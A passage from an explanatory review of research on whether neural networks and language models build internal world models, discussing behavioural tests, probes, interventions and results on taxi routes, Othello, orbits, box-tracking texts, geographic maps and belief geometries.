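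Two networks can learn the same task from the same data, give the same answers and place the numbers on the same circle in their first layer, but differ in whether their computation factors through the sum. The task and the geometry of the first layer are therefore not enough to identify the state that a network uses. A claim about that state has to specify the cut, the coordinates of M and the aspect of the output that M is supposed to explain, and it applies to the network tested. If that network runs several algorithms in parallel, the claim may be true of only one of them.

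## Tests of behaviour without looking inside

Most of the experiments so far required access to a network's activations. Researchers can also test a network from its outputs alone, because a computation that factors through the state of the world can't depend on how the world reached that state.

If two histories, u and v, lead to the same state, then uw and vw also lead to the same state for any continuation w, so the network must give the same output after both. For the ring counter, 1000 and 0100 both end on cell 1, so a network that answers yes to 1000111 must also answer yes to 0100111. If the outputs match for every such pair and every continuation, they factor through the state by the same-value condition, and a single mismatch shows that they don't. When two histories lead to different states, the outputs should differ after some continuation, as they do for 1000 and 1100 after 11.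 A lookup table with the right answer for every string passes both tests, so passing them doesn't prove that a network has a simple internal state.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned these two requirements into metrics for worlds with finitely many states and deterministic rules. They start from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that it may take a long continuation to tell two different states apart. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, for instance, every column is a legal choice until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states, so it would score almost perfectly on a test of single moves.

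Under these metrics, a model *accepts* a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. To measure *compression*, the researchers take two histories that lead to the same state and sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first. The pair passes only if the model also accepts all 30 after the second. To measure *distinction*, they take two histories that lead to different states and look for continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. *Precision* is the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that correspond to real differences between the states. The random Connect 4 program has a recall of zero because it accepts everything.

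The compression test is severe because a pair fails if the model rejects even one of the 1,500 tokens in thirty 50-token continuations. If a model wrongly rejected one token in 1,000, independently each time, only 22 percent of pairs would pass. A model can therefore score low because it makes rare errors on long sequences or because it constantly misidentifies the state.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

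In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used records of New York taxi rides to build routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, but not the map. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

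| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first network found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. Its low recall is partly a result of training on shortest routes, since even a perfect predictor of these routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn away from the destination. But this doesn't explain the low compression score, because the shortest route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

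The random-walk network had the most training data, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the first network. The amount of data probably isn't the main reason for its better scores, because the traffic network was equally large and had 1.7 billion tokens but did no better than the first. Even the random-walk network's compression score fell from 100 percent for continuations of one token to 50 percent for complete ones.

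Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each network's routes imply. Their algorithm kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever it could, and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. For comparison, the researchers randomly relabelled turns in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just randomly mislabelled turns.

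They then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal turn picked at random. The table gives the share of trips that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

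Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* uses this experiment to explain why a coherent model matters, since a system with a consistent street map could easily find another route. The article describes the detours as blocked streets, but the experiment replaced individual turns. The random-walk network also did not show the collapse that the article reports.

The two versions of Othello-GPT scored differently on the same metrics. The version trained on random games scored 98 percent on compression, but the one trained on championship games scored 0 percent, although a two-layer probe could read about 91 percent of the squares from its activations. Similarly, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set of seating puzzles but scored only 21 percent on compression for partly specified ones.

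### Learning new tasks from a few examples

The metrics above evaluate a network without training it further. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested how networks generalize when they learn something new. Their *inductive bias probe* trains the network further on many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, then compares the network's answers on inputs it hasn't seen, without reading its activations.

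For the ring counter, a task might label cells 0 and 1 "red" and cells 2 and 3 "blue". If only the weights after Z can change, the tracking network will generalize from the string 1000 to 0100, but the lookup network won't, just as a probe on it couldn't generalize to 0011. This test can therefore distinguish two networks whose original outputs are identical, which compression and distinction cannot do.

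For worlds with finitely many states and tasks with two possible answers, the probe gives two scores:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that gives every input the same answer always gives the same answer for inputs that share a state, but never distinguishes one state from another.

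On Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. An untrained transformer did at least as well, with 0.71 and 0.84. But the trained transformer learned to tell which player had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained one. The scores also depend on the amount of new training. When the number of examples per task increased from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

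The correlations that Vafa and colleagues report are not evidence for their conclusion that networks with better scores transfer better to new tasks. They combine the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this combined score and accuracy on three board tasks, but omit the signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations have the same magnitudes but all three are negative, largely because an untrained recurrent network has the highest combined score and nearly the lowest accuracy.

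The probe's other finding is more convincing. The networks tended to give the same answers for different Othello boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the board, the boards they produced were often wrong but had exactly the right legal moves. This fits the original training, which required the networks to predict moves, not boards.

### Forces from orbits

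In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the coordinates of each body at regular intervals. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes no planet moves.

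They then gave the network 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples. The answers were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. It also did badly at predicting the force on each planet in our solar system after they trained it on 1 percent of the true values.

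To find out which law the force predictions followed, the researchers trained the network on the size of the force in about 9,000 systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to each of five samples of its predictions. In the formulas, m1 and m2 are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

| Source | Law |
|---|---|
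| Newton | F ∝ m1m2/r² |
| Sample 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| Sample 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m1)) |
| Sample 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| Sample 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| Sample 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples when it was applied to a simple predictor that received the true state, so the method can work. But it returns some formula even for erratic predictions. The table is good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network computes any of these formulas.

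The size of the force also depends on the planet's mass, which the orbits hardly reveal. The simulation ignored the pull between planets, and a planet is too light to move its sun noticeably, so two planets with different masses can follow practically the same path. A model could therefore predict positions perfectly while ignoring mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two force values from each test system in the training data, and found similarly poor results for pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The objection also doesn't apply to the forces in our solar system, because the researchers scaled the largest force on each orbit to 1.

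In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and even the tokens for neighbouring positions start out unrelated. In the trained network, a linear function of the token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that the network can't calculate distances or forces without accurate positions. This can be only part of the explanation, because the network predicted positions very precisely and must have handled fine differences between them somehow.

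They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, with coordinates given as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions the transformers could use. They then fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape and orientation of the ellipse.

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, but the two descriptions are codes for the same state, like the numbered cells and the cells on a circle. For a planet orbiting a known sun in a known direction, position and velocity determine the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and vice versa.

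With finitely many states, the inductive bias probe depends only on which inputs share a state, which Vafa and colleagues count as an advantage over ordinary probes. But the tasks in the orbital experiment are linear functions of Newton's variables. A network that stored the ellipse instead of those variables might do poorly on these tasks even if it represented the orbit completely.

Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unclear whether their Newtonian network would pass it. They also didn't intervene on the network to test whether it uses the force. Every orbit in their data has the same sun, so the force is a fixed function of the current position. The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one, so predictive accuracy was not a reason to prefer Newton's variables.

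### The street map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) replied to the taxi study in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations whether the taxi was there with at least 90 percent accuracy. To test whether the network uses this information about position, they subtracted the direction for the current intersection at one layer and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that leads to the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so in only 8 percent of cases when the edit used a random intersection instead.

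The network also represents the streets, though less clearly. When the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the network a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 percent of streets. A separate set of directions encodes the bearing of the destination. Removing this set left the turns legal but made the network much worse at reaching distant places.

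Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the network losing track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections along overlapping directions, with most of the variation in 244 dimensions. When a long trip is still far from its destination, which is very rare in the training data, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the real one. Such errors would be systematic, which may be why the reconstructed map looked worse than one with random mistakes. Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves, as Othello networks did when tested with the inductive bias probe, and still have an accurate map.

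The compression test shows the disagreement most clearly. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the right intersection. The network went wrong during the continuation. When the researchers moved the destination further away but kept the same routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

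These failures are still real. A transformer can look back at the earlier turns, so two routes can produce the same correct position when they meet but different errors later. In that case, the network's future outputs don't factor through the position.

For the network trained on shortest routes, the two kinds of evidence are consistent. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy, and their edits usually failed. The earlier probe's 91 percent accuracy was an average over test examples, which can hide poor results at rarely visited intersections.

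### Training for a more consistent state

A different training objective might make a transformer's current activations support prediction of the whole future, rather than only the next output. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a small second network alongside the transformer to predict the transformer's next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. They prove that if both this prediction and the next-token probabilities are exact, the current activations are a sufficient statistic for the whole future. This is because the activations give the probabilities of the next token, the token and the activations give the next activations, and so on to the end of the sequence.

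The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact state, however, because a complete copy of the history would also satisfy both conditions. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues on random walks, the method of Teoh and colleagues let a probe recover 95 percent of streets, up from 82 percent, but raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.56.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, 2026) train a transformer to predict several future tokens at once. This makes its representations of histories that lead to the same future more similar, but it can also encourage illegal shortcuts, so they also train the predicted activations to match those on the actual route. On shortest taxi routes, their best version raised compression from 0.11 to 0.14 and success under 1 percent detours from 69 to 73 percent, but distinction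 precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29. So far, changing the training routes has made much more difference than changing the objective.

### Judging by outputs or by internals

Li and colleagues' equations connect the two standards. If two inputs have the same M but different outputs, M can't be a causally complete world model, so at least one of the equations φ1 = g∘f1∘α and φ2∘g = f2 must fail, though the outputs don't show which. In the taxi network, the first equation seems to fail on difficult trips because f1 computes the wrong position. These failures don't rule out a complete world model on ordinary trips, or a causal world model of only some aspects of the output.

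People who test behaviour have good reasons to distrust internal evidence. Vafa and colleagues argue that large networks are hard to interpret and that what researchers find inside may not match how a network behaves on new data. A probe may be able to read many different states from the same activations, but it can't determine which one the network uses. Behavioural tests also work on any system that accepts inputs and returns outputs. They measure what its users care about, such as whether a taxi route follows real streets, which an accurate internal map doesn't guarantee.

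Beckmann and colleagues reply that a network can make the same wrong turn for several reasons. It may have the wrong map, track its position incorrectly on the right one, misidentify which turns are legal, or head in the wrong direction. They suggest studying these abilities separately instead of asking whether a network "has a world model".

Behavioural tests show whether, and over what range of inputs, a network's outputs are consistent with the state of the world. Internal tests are needed to establish whether the network produces those outputs through a simple representation of that state, and they can locate a fault precisely enough to test a repair. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, success under adversarial detours rose from 63 to 72 percent and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its position therefore explains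 some of the network's incoherence, but almost a third of the compression tests still failed with this correction.

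## Evidence from pretrained language models

General language models are trained on text that people wrote, and nobody can calculate the state of the writing process at a given word, which would include what the writer knew, wanted and was describing. Researchers therefore have neither an exact φ1 to check a readout against nor a best possible forecast to measure how much of the output a world model explains, both of which the earlier experiments relied on. They have to choose M themselves, and if they fail to find it, they learn only that this M is hard to read in these coordinates. Any M that people can name will also leave most of the next word undetermined, so it will be at best a partial or local world model.

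To deal with the missing state, some researchers write texts about small invented worlds, such as a row of beakers, whose state anyone can work out from the text. Others choose facts found in reference works, such as a city's coordinates. A 2026 study searched for the geometry of beliefs without choosing M in advance.

### Beakers, keys and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied the pretrained models BART and T5 after training them further on texts about objects whose states change. The Alchemy texts describe the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The model predicts the next instruction, and M is the contents of every beaker. The TextWorld texts come from a text adventure game with doors, keys and chests. For these texts, M is a list of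 facts about the objects, each true, false or still unknown.

BART and T5 have an encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the continuation. The encoder's representations of the tokens that first describe a beaker can therefore contain information about what happens to it later. Li, Nye and Andreas trained a linear probe to predict the beaker's final contents from those representations. In TextWorld, they used the representations of every mention of an object. The table gives the share of objects for which the probe was entirely right and the share of texts for which it was right about every object.

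| Source of the prediction | Alchemy objects | Alchemy texts | TextWorld objects | TextWorld texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and trained further | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Network trained only on these texts | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

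Much of the accuracy on beakers requires no tracking, because the input includes their initial contents. The probe on T5 makes about 30 percent fewer errors than a probe on random weights in Alchemy, and 88 percent fewer in TextWorld. Most of this improvement comes from pretraining on general text, since the network trained only on the task did little or no better than random weights on individual beakers.

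To test whether the models use the state, the researchers took two texts with the same beakers, the first ending with the first beaker drained and the second with the second beaker drained. They replaced the activations for the second beaker's description in the first text with those from the second text. The edited activations should represent both beakers as empty, a combination that neither text produced. With this edit, 75.4 percent of T5's next instructions made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7 percent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 percent.

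This is an interchange intervention on part of a cut, and it supports a local causal world model of one aspect of the output, namely whether the next instruction treats a beaker as empty. But in both texts the last instruction drained a beaker completely. Activations that recorded only that someone drained the beaker, and not how much was left, would also pass the test. Texts in which the last instruction drained only half a beaker would distinguish the two explanations.

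### A tag for removed objects

Experiments on later models found a mark of roughly this kind. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models text that listed the contents of seven boxes, then instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Most of the experiments used CodeLlama-13B, and some used the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

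Linear probes at CodeLlama's last token could tell whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90 percent accuracy, where chance was about 50 percent. Probes for predicting which box each object was in stayed below 30 percent, where chance was about 12 percent. Both figures cover only objects that the text mentions. The box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers either, so the model seems to gather what it needs from earlier tokens when it reaches the question, rather than work through the instructions one by one.

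CodeLlama and Llama may differ from BART and T5 partly because of their architecture. In CodeLlama and Llama, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the representation formed at a box's first description can't change when a later sentence empties the box. The contents of the queried box are also the answer the model is about to give, so a representation of them is not an emergent world model, however accurately a probe decodes it.

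Tang and colleagues then examined how the models handle removal. In the removal instruction, probes found a signal for "removed" at both the object's token and the box number. Erasing it at the object's token made CodeLlama name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The signal the model uses therefore marks an object as removed without recording which box it left. This causes no errors in the standard test, because each object is in only one box.

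The finding predicts errors on types of text that the standard test doesn't include. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three such types and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. "Remove the pill from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
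| Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first row tests the same-value condition. Removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it doesn't change the state, so the answer should be the same with or without that sentence. A reader might assume the instruction was a mistake and remove the hat from Box 3 instead, but that explanation doesn't work for the second row. On these texts, the models' outputs don't factor through the contents of the boxes.

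Erasing the tag at a single layer brought the missing object back in 59 to 74 percent of the failures in the first two rows, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. In the third row, erasing the tag fixed only 24 percent of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the instructions right. Llama-3.1-70B almost never fails in that row, so it can't be relying only on a tag on the object.

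*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from interventions on texts in which objects change places. The model answers by changing one local link between an object and its place and then looking that link up, rather than rebuilding the state of the whole scene after the swap.

### Maps and timelines

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) chose an M that doesn't depend on a story. They ran the names of places, people, works of art and news events through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear functions from the last token's activations to coordinates or dates. For the 70-billion-parameter model, R² on new names was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. It was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates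 of songs, films and books. More flexible probes were only slightly better.

The activations might encode only each place's country, and the probe might supply each country's coordinates. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the countries left out. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction but at the wrong point. So the activations arrange countries somewhat geographically, but part of the map comes from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the activations could produce the same pattern if they encoded regions larger than countries.

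To test for a causal effect, Gurnee and Tegmark took a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model. The neuron's value had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They fixed it at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", and this could change the predicted next token in every case they tried. The neuron therefore influences the dates the model predicts, but the test covers much less than the readout that gave the high R². They say they conjecture, but don't show, that the model uses these representations in a fuller causal model of the world.

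It is doubtful whether the maps are *learned*, and Li and colleagues use this study as their example of a result that needs more work on that point. Barenholtz got much of the same accuracy from fixed word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues explain why by extending their derivation of the circle of months to lines and maps. If a series of years is spaced evenly at positions x from −1 to 1, and the association between two years fades with the gap between them as exp(−|x − x′|/σ), then the coordinates of the embeddings are again waves, with the slowest waves the largest. The curve stays open because a timeline has two ends.

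A linear probe can recover the date by adding up these waves. If associations fade slowly (large σ), the waves it needs approach sin(πx/2), sin(3πx/2) and so on, and

x = (8/π²) (sin(πx/2) − sin(3πx/2)/9 + sin(5πx/2)/25 − …)

The first wave accounts for 96/π⁴, or 98.6 percent, of the variance in x, so a probe could read dates almost perfectly from one coordinate derived from word-pair counts. Real text is less regular. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which articles mention unusually often. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that association depends only on distance. The resulting patterns vary slowly across the map, and similar ones appear in word embeddings and in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

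None of this makes the maps spurious. In one version of their theory, each word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is largest at zero. Words with similar favourite times then appear together more often than chance. The variable t belongs to the world behind the text, so the co-occurrence counts carry real information about W, and the equation φ1 = g∘f1∘α (whose g is the readout) may hold quite well, even if f1 deserves little of the credit.

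In fixed embeddings, "May" lies out of place among the months because it is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, when the prompt makes clear that a month is meant, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer. This improvement depends on context and can't come from counts alone, so it is a better candidate for a learned representation than the circle itself.

### Looking for beliefs without choosing them

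A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a recognizable property of the text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder in a four-step search of Gemma-2-9B for shapes like the belief triangles of transformers trained on Mess3.

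1. Take the 16,384 features of a published autoencoder for layer 20, and group those whose directions lie near a common low-dimensional subspace. Levinson did this twice, with 512 and 768 groups.
2. For each group, run the model on web text and add up what the group's features contribute to the activations.
3. Fit shapes with two to seven corners to these sums, describing each point by weights on the corners. The weights add up to 1, as the probabilities in a belief do.
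4. Keep the groups that three or more corners fit well, with little gain from adding another.

Levinson selected thirteen groups of features for testing, eleven with three corners and two with four. Only three random groups passed the same screen. On a transformer trained on five known processes at once, the method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

A triangle can also arise without any beliefs. Suppose one feature responds to recipes, another to contracts and a third to chat. Each passage activates one of them, so the points gather at three corners, even though the model never represents a text as probably a recipe but possibly a contract. Levinson calls this a *tiling artefact*, and argues that the best single feature should then predict the model's output as well as the weights do. The test compares the two on the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities vary most, once for passages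 near the corners and once for passages in the interior, where a belief would be uncertain.

The weights predicted better near the corners for three of the thirteen groups and in the interior for four. Two groups passed both tests, so five passed at least one. According to the text and the results, no random group passed either test, though a table caption mentions one that did.

The test is weaker than it looks because it compares three weights with a single feature. The weights add up to 1, so they contain two independent numbers, and the feature contains only one. In the example, the weights can separate contracts from chat and the recipe feature can't, so a tiling could pass the test. Comparing the weights with two features at a time would be fairer. The p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, add little evidence. With 50 tokens, the smallest possible value is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, and it means only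 that the weights did better than the feature on every token, all measured on the same passages.

Levinson also pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. Eight groups had corners distinct enough for this test, and they scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Each score is the best from nine settings of the push's strength and duration, so small differences mean little.

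Prediction and intervention agreed for only one group, of six features. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. Near the corners, the weights predicted better than the best feature for 98 percent of tokens, with an average R² of 0.27 against 0.22. The group also had the highest steering score, 0.42. Steering between the third-person and first-person corners worked in 67 percent of cases in one direction and 43 percent in the other. But the second-person corner is doubtful, because the judge recognized its description in only 7 percent of unedited texts, although 78 percent of the passages near any corner were near this one.

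The group failed in the interior, where the weights had an average R² of about zero and the best single feature had 0.09. The interior is where a belief differs from a label, because the model would be unsure there which case applies. The evidence for this group therefore fits a few distinct styles of address better than a probability distribution over them. The two groups that passed both prediction tests had no steering test, because their corners were too hard to describe. Levinson presents all this as preliminary.

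### Conditions still untested

Nobody can yet check φ1 for such a group, because its M is a description that language models proposed after the search. Levinson says that confirming beliefs would require texts with reliable labels for the hidden variable. For graded beliefs, the labels would also need to include the right probabilities.

The evidence for the maps still lacks an experiment that edits the whole readout. If the model uses the map to compute its answers, moving Lyon to Oslo's coordinates inside the model should change its answers about distance, climate and neighbouring countries together. There would be no reason to expect this if the answers came from fixed associations between words.

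The studies of beakers and boxes have exact states and real interventions, but they don't establish which kinds of text a local world model covers. Their texts follow a few templates, and none of the experiments tests the same readout on a novel or a news report that mentions a box. The language models they use also all date from 2024 or earlier, so it is unknown whether current models still use a tag for removed objects.
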